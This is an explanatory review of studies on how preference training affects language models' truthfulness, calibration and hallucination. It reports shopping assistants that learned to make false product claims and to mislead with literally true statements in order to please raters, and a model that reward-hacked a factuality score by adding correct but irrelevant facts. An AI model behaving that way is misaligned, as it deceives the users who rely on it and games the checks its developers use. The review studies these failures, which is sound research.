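Training helped slightly when the product had the feature and did great harm when it did not. With equal numbers of all three cases, the share of answers that matched the assistant's information fell from 71% to 44%. Satisfaction improved, however, with more than 80% of the trained model's answers receiving the top rating, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase.

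Rewarding immediate satisfaction explains this well. A buyer who hears that a cheap phone supports 5G is pleased until they discover that it doesn't. A person or simulated user who rates the conversation before then will reward the false claim. The study is therefore stronger evidence that training for immediate satisfaction is dangerous than it is evidence about how professional annotators behave.

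Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They define a "bullshit index", following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that disregards the truth:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement being true and whether it asserts that statement. The index is near 0 when assertions closely follow those probabilities and near 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it became confused about it.

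Part of the increase may come from the formula. The correlation, r, is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of statements the model asserts. In the shopping results above, q rises from 40% to 83%, which would reduce r by about a quarter even if the model's probabilities for asserted and unasserted statements stayed the same. The index, like the stereotype test, can therefore get worse because a model answers yes to nearly everything. In this case, though, the false claims show that answering yes did harm.

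Liang and colleagues used an AI judge to look for paltering, or using literally true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios but only about 7.9% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. Such judgments are also subjective. People who labeled examples agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with scores of 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The counts of false product claims are more reliable because the researchers knew what information the assistant had.

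### GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

Preference training left the average accuracy of a much larger model almost unchanged. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterward. Individual scores changed more, rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad exam and from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative section of the Graduate Record Examination, but falling from 90.9% to 84.1% on the writing portion of the SAT. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each exam has a limited number of questions.

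If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% probability to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

In theory, RLHF can make a model more confident in an answer without teaching it anything new about which answer is true. Suppose a model initially gives one answer a probability of 67% and the only alternative 33%, and raters prefer the first answer 60% of the time. With a penalty weight of β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds by about 7.6, which raises the first answer's probability to 94%.

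This change is partly reversible. In a brief experiment for *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a model trained with RLHF appeared very miscalibrated, but raising its "temperature" to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. Raising the temperature to T means taking each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, which evens out the probabilities without changing their order. In the example above, a temperature of 2.5 would reduce 94% to about 75%. The same temperature worked on every test, so the model's probabilities had apparently kept much of their information about which answers were right. The researchers caution that more intensive training might cause distortions that temperature can't repair.

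A temperature correction is useful to software that uses a model's probabilities, but much less useful to someone reading a biography, who sees only that Yo-Yo Ma "was born in 1951" and cannot tell how much probability the model gave to that year.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured calibration at successive stages of training and found that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, damaged it significantly. The damage grew with longer tuning. Three further passes of RLHF made no significant difference. Li and colleagues measured something different but also found that most of the harm came before the reward model was used.

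### Confidence without self-knowledge

Calibration can also improve without a model getting better at recognizing its own errors. The improvement Leng and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B on math problems came mainly from more correct answers. They also measured how often a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. On the same problems, with step-by-step reasoning, this was about 51% before PPO and 52% afterward. Random confidence scores would give 50%, so the model's stated confidence was almost no help in deciding which answers to trust, before or after PPO.

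Overconfidence can have causes other than raters' tastes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score of zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing Ma's birth year correctly therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Developers who select models by such scores encourage guessing even if no human rater prefers it. The conversational format may also contribute, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

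Deliberately rewarding sycophancy had little measurable effect on calibration in a small recent test. For *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B for two passes with a reward for agreeing with users. Calibration error rose by only 0.006 compared with the untrained model. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the test did not show the collapse named in the title. After the researchers corrected the probabilities, the error was 0.042, slightly above the 0.037 of a comparison model. Two passes may have been too few, and the researchers propose testing longer training.

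### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time; invented information fell from 41% to 21% | Smallest model slightly less truthful; lower scores in translation and on two reading tests |
| Li and colleagues | Missed wrongdoing fell from 56.8% to about 40% | TruthfulQA accuracy down 25%; agreement with stereotypes up 150% |
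| Wen and colleagues | Human approval up 6 to 14 points | Evaluators' error rates up 7 to 16 points |
| Chandna and colleagues | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with full passages | None found, but no human evaluation |
| Liang and colleagues | Top satisfaction ratings up 48% | False claims about missing features rose from 11.8% to 67.9% |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Exam average almost unchanged, from 73.7% to 74.0% | Worse calibration |
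| Leng and colleagues | Math accuracy rose from 55% to 74% | Higher calibration error in most tests when training prompts asked for confidence |

Raters in these studies had different goals. OpenAI's labelers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but they also had instructions to consider truthfulness and reward humility. The hh-rlhf data covers helpfulness and harmlessness, without a specific emphasis on truth. The shopping assistants learned from immediate satisfaction alone, and they showed the largest increase in false claims. Models seem to stay more accurate when the people who set the training target ask for accuracy, though no study in the table varied only the instructions.

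Labelers' preference for InstructGPT reflects several qualities. In the final evaluations, labelers generally had to put truthfulness first, but when the stakes were low, they were to rank a much more helpful answer above a slightly more truthful one. An 85% win rate therefore cannot show how much accuracy improved, which is why the separate count of invented information matters.

The scorers also differed in how easily they could check the answer. In summarization, where InstructGPT invented less, labelers could read the source text. The shopper saw only a price, and the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment never saw the passage. Chandna and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that access to the text matters. Using the same model and prompting, they obtained 72% accuracy with full passages and little better than chance without them. But they restored the text to both the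 reward model and the policy, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better scoring from the effect of letting the policy read the answer.

TruthfulQA accuracy in Li and colleagues' models fell mostly during SFT, so access to evidence cannot explain the drop. The quality of the answers a model imitates probably matters more at that stage. InstructGPT's SFT used answers that labelers wrote for the purpose, while Li and colleagues used preferred answers from hh-rlhf, which a language model had generated. If the generated answers contained more errors, the same training method would produce a less truthful model.

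Model size may also matter. The smallest InstructGPT lost some truthfulness while larger ones gained, and GPT-4 kept its average exam score. A larger model usually has more knowledge for training to draw out, while a small one may learn to answer fluently without knowing the right answer. But OpenAI's models also had different data and labelers from the open models in the other studies, so size is only one possible explanation.

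The studies measured accuracy in different ways. After preference training, InstructGPT scored higher on TruthfulQA when people judged its free-form answers, while Pythia and Llama scored lower when they had to copy an option from a list. GPT-4's exams tested whether the model ranked the right answer first, while calibration tested the probability it gave that answer. Training can exaggerate the gaps between the answers' probabilities without changing their order, so a model's exam scores can stay the same while its calibration worsens.

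## Experiments with training facts the model does not know

Most of the loss of truthfulness in Li and colleagues' models came during SFT, and both true and false statements in the training answers could have caused it. Suppose a training biography correctly gives the birth year of an obscure violinist who never appeared in the model's pre-training text. The model cannot recall the year, so it can only memorize it or learn to state a plausible year whenever someone asks about a musician. If it learns to state plausible years, it will produce false biographies of other people.

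### More accurate biographies, less accurate models

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot experiment in which Llama 2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people for training and 183 for testing. The pre-trained model wrote some training biographies from memory and others using retrieved passages, which made its writing more accurate. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on these biographies and tested how well it wrote without retrieval.

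| Version of the model | FActScore | Correct / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pre-trained, with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO preferring retrieval-based biographies to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

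SFT on the more accurate text produced the less accurate model, but the gap is only 2.2 points and the results have no error margins, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. The two DPO results are much further apart. The model trained to prefer retrieval-based biographies made nearly 35 false claims per biography, and fewer correct claims than before training.

A likely reason is that DPO trains a model to reproduce whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Here, much of the difference was detail the model did not have in memory, so it learned to include such detail and made it up. When both biographies come from the model's memory, the main difference is which claims are right.

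The two DPO runs also differed in how Lin and colleagues chose the preferred biographies. For the retrieval pairs, they chose by source, so some preferred biographies may have been less accurate than the rejected ones. For the other run, they ranked the model's own biographies with FActScore, which they also used for testing.

### FLAME's training method

Lin and colleagues used the pilot's lesson to design a method for general instructions and tested it on Llama 2 70B. Their standard pipeline began with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers. They then had the resulting model judge its own answers for helpfulness and trained it on those judgments with DPO, using no human preference labels.

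FLAME changes both the SFT and DPO steps. A model first classifies which instructions call for facts. SFT then uses the pre-trained model's own answers for those instructions and human answers for creative and other requests. In the DPO step, a second reward model checks claims against retrieved text. The answers it scores highest and lowest for each factual instruction form an extra preference pair, unless they differ too much in helpfulness.

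The table gives results for biographies. The win rates come from GPT-4's comparisons with the standard model on 805 general instructions.

| Version of Llama 2 70B | FActScore | Correct / false claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, shown five example biographies | 53.1 | 15.3 / 13.5 | – |
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50% by definition |
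| FLAME's SFT, standard DPO | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 50.4% |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

FLAME scored 5.6 points higher than standard training, but still below the pre-trained model. Standard training made the answers longer, which raised the number of both correct and false claims. FLAME kept the additional correct claims and removed about a fifth of the false ones. For a little-known actress, Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME's was relatively short.

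Changing the SFT answers accounted for 4.0 of the 5.6 points. On two other sets of factual instructions, the factuality pairs in DPO contributed more than the SFT change. Training on factuality pairs alone, which Lin and colleagues liken to Tian and colleagues' method, cut the win rate to 40.8%.

With 805 instructions, a win rate of 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. It is consistent with Lin and colleagues' claim that FLAME did not reduce helpfulness, but it does not show an improvement.

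### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Even the retrieval-based biographies contained many unsupported claims, so the pilot cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar facts from that of false ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by using short factual questions, such as what the capital of a country is, with only correct answers.

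They first asked the pre-trained model each question many times, each time after a different set of worked examples, and sorted the facts into four groups:

| Group | The pre-trained model's answers |
|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its top answer is always right |
| MaybeKnown | Its top answer is sometimes right |
| WeaklyKnown | Its top answer is never right, but random sampling sometimes gives the right one |
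| Unknown | It never gives the right answer |

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on new questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. This is overfitting in the strict sense. Learning one country's capital does not help the model with another's, so it can fit an unknown fact only by memorizing it.

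Early stopping prevented most of the damage. When accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the model had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. The large drops in accuracy came when training continued to 50 passes through the data. Filtering out the unknown facts reduced this risk, as did changing their answers to "I don't know", though changing the answers also made the model decline many questions.

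Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, Google's PaLM 2-M. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in three other models. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Test accuracy peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

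Early stopping therefore preserves old knowledge mainly by preventing the model from learning new facts. By the end of full training, the model had learned about 7,600 new facts. If it lost 15% of the comparable facts it knew before training, it would forget more than it learned if it had started with more than about 50,000 of them.

Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts. But strictly filtering the training data can also make a model worse at recalling facts it barely knows. Training only on HighlyKnown facts lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from roughly 15% to 5%.

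### Why accurate labels do not prevent the problem

Better evidence, instructions or raters can reduce annotator bias, but these experiments involved no biased choice to correct. When a careful annotator looks up an obscure date and adds it to a training answer, the answer becomes more accurate but may now contain a fact the model does not know.

Whether a fact is unfamiliar depends on the model as well as the text. Training on the same biography could harm a small model but not a large one. Developers cannot detect this by auditing the dataset alone, so they also have to test the pre-trained model on its facts.

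Ratings of the finished model may not reveal lost knowledge either. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT model for 16 passes over the data because its human ratings kept improving, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' models began losing known facts after one or two passes. The models and data were very different, so InstructGPT may not have lost any knowledge. But if it did, raters who miss most factual errors would probably not have noticed.

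### Imitating the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a model answers questions about subjects it does not know. They propose that training teaches the model a "blind guess" for such questions, which is the single distribution of answers that would give the lowest total loss if used for every unfamiliar training question. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the blind guess is the mix of answers attached to those questions. If those answers are all confident birth years, the blind guess is a confident birth year.

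Kang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B on different sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the unfamiliar questions had only B or C as answers. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four options, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

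The researchers also trained models on trivia questions. Labeling the unfamiliar questions "I don't know" taught the models to abstain more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned at random, the models abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the effect depended on which questions had the label.

Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. In one test, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earned, on average,

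2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

When abstaining lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, guessing could never score lower than abstaining, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored zero, guessing had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of a correct answer was above 0.6, and the model increasingly abstained.

Abstention works only if something inside the model differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found such a difference in a model trained on biographies of invented people. The model gave confident wrong details about people absent from its training data, but was less confident in these than in details about people it had seen.

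### Conservative reward models

Reward models can also make blind guesses about unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones. When they were all wrong, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

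A reward model that underrates an unfamiliar claim may lead the policy to leave out something true, while one that overrates it rewards the policy for inventing similar claims. Kang and colleagues therefore trained "conservative" reward models, which avoid giving high scores to unfamiliar claims.

Kang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write the reward model's training examples and scored them with FActScore, adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. The reward model was built on the same Llama model, so subjects unfamiliar to one were unfamiliar to the other. Llama made many errors on those subjects, and the reward model learned to associate unfamiliarity with low scores. For comparison, they also trained a standard reward model on answers by GPT-3.5, which could contain true claims that Llama had no way to recognize.

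| Share of claims that were true | SFT | RL with standard reward model | RL with conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two models trained with reinforcement learning made about the same number of true claims, but the one with the conservative reward model made far fewer false ones. It also made at least as many true claims as the SFT model. When asked about the television series *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a yellow dog and his owner. The conservatively trained model described the series as short films featuring puppets, and FActScore's checker still marked that description as partly wrong.

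Familiarity may not explain the whole improvement. Both reward models scored text by a Llama model, but the conservative one had learned from text by another version of that model, while the standard one had learned from GPT-3.5's writing. The conservative one could have been more accurate simply because the text it scored resembled its training data. Kang and colleagues also used FActScore for both training and evaluation.

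### Competing explanations

These studies share the idea that a model trained on facts it cannot recall learns to make claims without recalling the facts. This explains invented answers about unfamiliar people well, but it less easily explains why a model starts to give wrong answers to questions it previously answered correctly, which is the kind of error Gekhman and colleagues measured.

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for that loss. The model might copy the habit of answering regardless of what it knows. It might run out of capacity to store facts. New facts might also interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. To distinguish between these explanations, they taught the model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

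The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, but with codes it never fell by more than 4. A general habit of answering, or a general lack of room, should have done similar damage in both cases. Mixing code fragments into the names gave intermediate results:

| Type of name (10,000 facts) | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss of accuracy on real places, in points |
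|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two code fragments | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one code fragment | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links each subject's representation to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also moves the answer for Milan towards Greece, to the extent that the two places' representations overlap. After M new facts, the typical disturbance to an old one is proportional to

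η √(M × s / d)

where η is the learning rate, s is the mean squared overlap between the new subjects and the old one, and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. The model forgets the old fact when the disturbance exceeds the margin by which the right answer led its closest rival. Four times as many new facts double the disturbance, and so does twice the overlap. The formula rests on idealized assumptions, and Kaplan and colleagues use it to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much.

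The experiment doesn't rule out every version of the habit explanation. A model could learn to skip recall only for names that look like those in its training data. Training on codes would then also leave its recall of facts about real cities unharmed. The test covers only facts the model already knew, so it isn't evidence against Kang and colleagues' account of unfamiliar questions.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest that training on unknown facts makes a model pay less attention to the name in a question and more to the surrounding words. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university, and taught a model the details of 2,000 of them. When they fine-tuned it on unknown facts of one type, such as birth years, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even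 a few unknown facts severely reduced accuracy if the training data contained no known facts of the same type.

The harm spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on similarly worded questions with a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. This is compatible with interference, since similar wording could also produce overlapping representations.

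The evidence that attention causes the harm is mixed. Penalizing changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors, including on real-world questions. But on those questions, attention to the names fell further with the penalty than without it. Dang and colleagues argue that this happened because the penalty also blocks the increase in attention that training on known facts normally brings.

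### Repairs and tests on larger models

As a remedy, Dang and colleagues put known facts at the end of training. When the last 20% of the training data consisted of known facts, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same data in shuffled order.

Kaplan and colleagues instead add an RLHF-like KL penalty that discourages the model from diverging from a copy saved after one pass over known facts. With this "self-distillation", the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 2 points of accuracy on known facts instead of 15, and learned nearly as many new ones. Penalizing changes to the model's weights worked much less well. If a model doesn't need to learn new facts, developers can train only its attention layers. In their experiment, this kept accuracy on known facts at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts.

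The model lost less accuracy when trained on ordinary instruction data. After SFT on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, its accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak but about 2.5 points below where it started. With self-distillation, accuracy ended about 3 points above where it started, and the model followed instructions slightly better than after ordinary SFT.

Larger models may also lose less accuracy when trained on unknown facts. Compared with training on known facts alone, adding unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 18 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 11 to 12 points in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Self-distillation reduced the drop in the larger models to 2 or 3 points. Training only the attention layers no longer protected the larger models' accuracy, and Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single component of those layers.

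There is little evidence from models with more than 8 billion parameters. Dang and colleagues say they verified their key findings on Qwen2.5-32B, but at the start of their appendix on other models they list only models of up to 8 billion parameters and call larger-scale training infeasible. They leave models of 70 billion parameters or more to future work. Lin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model but did not sort its training facts into known and unknown, so the drop from 53.1 to 44.7 after standard SFT could also come from the model's longer answers.

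## Trials of training on a factuality score

In Lin and colleagues' pilot, a model became more accurate when it learned to prefer the better of its own biographies. Tian and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as FactTune, and their results are the strongest early evidence that training on a factuality score works. Other researchers have since extended it to longer answers, to models that reason at length before replying, and to questions a model should decline. But a score can also rise because a model keeps to easier subjects, says less or answers fewer questions, so any evaluation of these gains should include what the models stopped saying.

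### FactTune's results

Tian and colleagues trained models on pairs of biographies of 296 people and tested them on biographies of 59 others. The second task had six questions about each medical condition, such as what its common symptoms are, with 150 conditions for training and 50 for testing. One version of FactTune ranked the answers in each pair by FActScore, and the other ranked them by the model's own consistency, without a reference text.

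| Version of Llama 2 7B | Biographies: precision | Correct / false claims | Medical answers: precision | Correct / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1% | 12.2 / 5.2 | 63.5% | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | 74.8% | 19.0 / 6.4 | 63.6% | 9.6 / 5.5 |
| FactTune, ranked by FActScore | 89.5% | 17.1 / 2.0 | 78.3% | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| FactTune, ranked by consistency | 84.6% | 11.3 / 2.1 | 70.4% | 11.4 / 4.8 |

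The version trained on FActScore rankings made 40% more correct claims per biography than the SFT model and about 60% fewer false ones, so it didn't gain precision just by writing less. Its share of false claims was 10.5%, compared with 25.2% for Llama 2 Chat, which is the 58% reduction that Tian and colleagues report. However, Llama 2 Chat made slightly more correct claims. The SFT model is the fairer comparison because it was also trained for the test task, while Llama 2 Chat is a general assistant.

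Applying FactTune to Llama 2 Chat raised precision from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions. Developers can therefore add factuality training after RLHF, though the gain here was smaller.

Ranking by consistency was less reliable. On medical questions, it increased Llama 1's false claims per answer from 6.3 to 6.9, though it also increased the number of correct claims. This may be because the ranking rewards consistent misconceptions, but Tian and colleagues did not test this.

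The training also changed the models' style. GPT-4 judged FactTune's answers less conversational than the SFT model's in 31 of 40 cases for Llama 1 and 21 of 32 for Llama 2. Some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. Tian and colleagues checked that the medical facts were relevant to the question, but did not measure which answers people preferred.

The people and medical conditions all had Wikipedia pages, and the test prompts resembled the training prompts. The results therefore show that accuracy gained on some well-known people carries over to others, but they do not show whether it carries over to obscure people or other kinds of questions.

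### Whether accuracy rose with the score

Gao and colleagues' simulations showed that a score can keep rising after true quality starts to fall. To test for this, Tian and colleagues paid crowdworkers to check answers from Llama 1 7B before and after FactTune. Each worker received an answer and the title of a Wikipedia article to check it against, then counted the facts and errors.

| Task | Judge | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after FactTune | Gain, in points |
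|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25 |
| Medical questions | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 18 |
| Medical questions | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27 |

The biographies became much more accurate by both measures, so any over-optimization was not severe enough to make accuracy fall. But FActScore missed a larger share of the remaining errors than it had before training. Its error rate went from about four-fifths of the rate found by human evaluation (33.1% against 41.8%) to about half (7.9% against 15.4%). Training on a score would tend to do this because it mainly removes the errors that the score detects.

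On medical questions, about a third of the increase in the score did not appear in the human ratings. The model may have learned to stick to claims that the Wikipedia article states plainly and to drop true claims that the checker had marked as unsupported. That would raise the score without making the answers more accurate.

The difference could also be noise. In the paper's main results, FactTune raised the same model's score on medical questions by only 8 points, from 63.0% to 70.7%, and the biography scores are about 10 points lower than in this check. So the gap between people and FActScore is no larger than the gap between two measurements of the same models.

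People also relied on the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore, so their agreement with it shows that the checking model reads Wikipedia reasonably well, not that Wikipedia is complete or correct. Tian and colleagues also had GPT-4 count errors, and its counts correlated closely with FActScore's.

### Rewarding detail

To reward detail as well as precision, *FactAlign* uses F1@100. Its training algorithm extends Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a relative of DPO that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer, not a pair. An answer is desirable if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. Even when every claim is correct, this requires

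2R / (1 + R) > 0.75, or R > 0.6

so a flawless answer with 60 claims or fewer still counts as undesirable.

A second set of labels counteracts the pressure to pad answers with guesses. *FactAlign* labels each sentence separately, as desirable only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. A sentence with four supported details and one unsupported one gets the same label as a sentence with five unsupported ones. The main experiments trained Gemma 2B for three rounds and collected new answers before each round, so that the labels described the model's current writing.

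In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report that the published gain was 24.8 points of F1@100. They could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five methods they tested. The training also included general preference data to keep the model helpful. Without that data, the published result was 0.41 points below the baseline, so the factuality labels did not produce the gain by themselves. The general data may have encouraged fuller answers, which F1@100 rewards, but the labels and the general data could also have worked only in combination.

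### Rewarding relevance

A model can also raise its score with facts that nobody asked for. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe an early run in which they asked the model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but mostly irrelevant to the question.

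Their reward has a term for each of these problems:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that VeriScore finds supported. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero but also penalizes very short answers. One supported claim out of one earns only 0.5, while 50 out of 50 earn 0.98.

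Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with online reinforcement learning. At each step the model wrote four new answers to a prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for online training. Running its steps in parallel cut the time to under five seconds.

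The table gives averages over six test sets. In the win rates, GPT-4o compares each model with the original one.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% by definition |
| DPO on pairs ranked by precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Online, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
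| Online, precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Online, all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Online, all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues examined its answers and found that it had added general statements that were correct but less relevant. This is reward hacking, because the answers scored better on both precision and detail while becoming less useful. The relevance term largely prevented this, and lowered precision by less than two points compared with rewarding precision alone. Chen and colleagues chose the version with the relevance term and no separate reward for detail as their main model.

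The detail term was probably too small to explain all of the difference between the two runs, some of which may be due to chance. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 supported claims to 38 adds only about 0.002 to the reward, the same as raising precision by a fifth of a percentage point.

Chen and colleagues credit both the reward and the online training for keeping answers helpful. The table suggests the reward mattered more. When precision was the only target, online training had a win rate 5.7 points higher than DPO's, and adding the relevance term raised it another 10.9 points. They did not try DPO on pairs that also accounted for relevance.

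These results cover more kinds of question than FactTune's. The six test sets include real user requests as well as biographies, and the training prompts were 7,000 varied questions written by another model. The main model's unsupported claims fell from 22.1 per answer to 10.8 while its supported claims rose, so it did not become more precise simply by saying less.

One of the gains is suspiciously large. On the Factory-Hard prompts, Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 22.2% before this training and 54.8% after it. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 22.3% and made just over half as many supported claims as the trained Llama. The trained Llama is unlikely to have known more about these difficult subjects than a model more than 80 times its size. It may instead have stated safer, more general facts. GPT-4o slightly preferred the original Llama's answers on these prompts.

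Chen and colleagues extracted and checked claims with different models in training than in the tests, and also used different judges of helpfulness. This guards against the quirks of one checker, but both checkers used VeriScore's procedure and Google Search, so they could make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues say they did not have people check the answers because of the cost. They also call the 23-point fall in unsupported claims a fall in the hallucination rate, although Song and colleagues had found that search results neither confirm nor contradict most such claims.

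### When it pays to say "I don't know"

In a long answer, a model can leave out an uncertain detail and still give other information. On a short question, such as the year of someone's birth, it can only answer or decline, so the reward for declining determines how confident it should be before answering.

Suppose that a correct answer earns c, a wrong one earns w and declining earns d. An answer with probability p of being right earns pc + (1 − p)w on average, which exceeds d when

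p > (d − w) / (c − w)

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) give the model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore scores higher on average than declining only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. At a 50% chance, answering earns an average of 0.5 points, compared with 1 for declining.

| Reward | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Answering pays above |
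|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Kang and colleagues | 2 | 0 | −3 | 60% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

TruthRL, a 2025 method from another group, uses a correctness-only reward but subtracts a point for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above one half. Without the penalty that threshold is zero, so even a one-in-a-thousand guess has a higher expected reward than declining.

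Kalai and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of two-thirds, the penalty is 2 points. Ren and colleagues' reward is the same scheme with 1 point added to every outcome, which doesn't change the best choice.

A model should answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold, but it has to estimate that chance itself. If its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, the reward can only make it answer everything or decline everything. In Kang and colleagues' trivia experiments, models learned to decline unfamiliar questions more often than familiar ones, which suggests that models have some usable signal of when they are likely to be wrong.

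### Fewer wrong answers, but no more right ones

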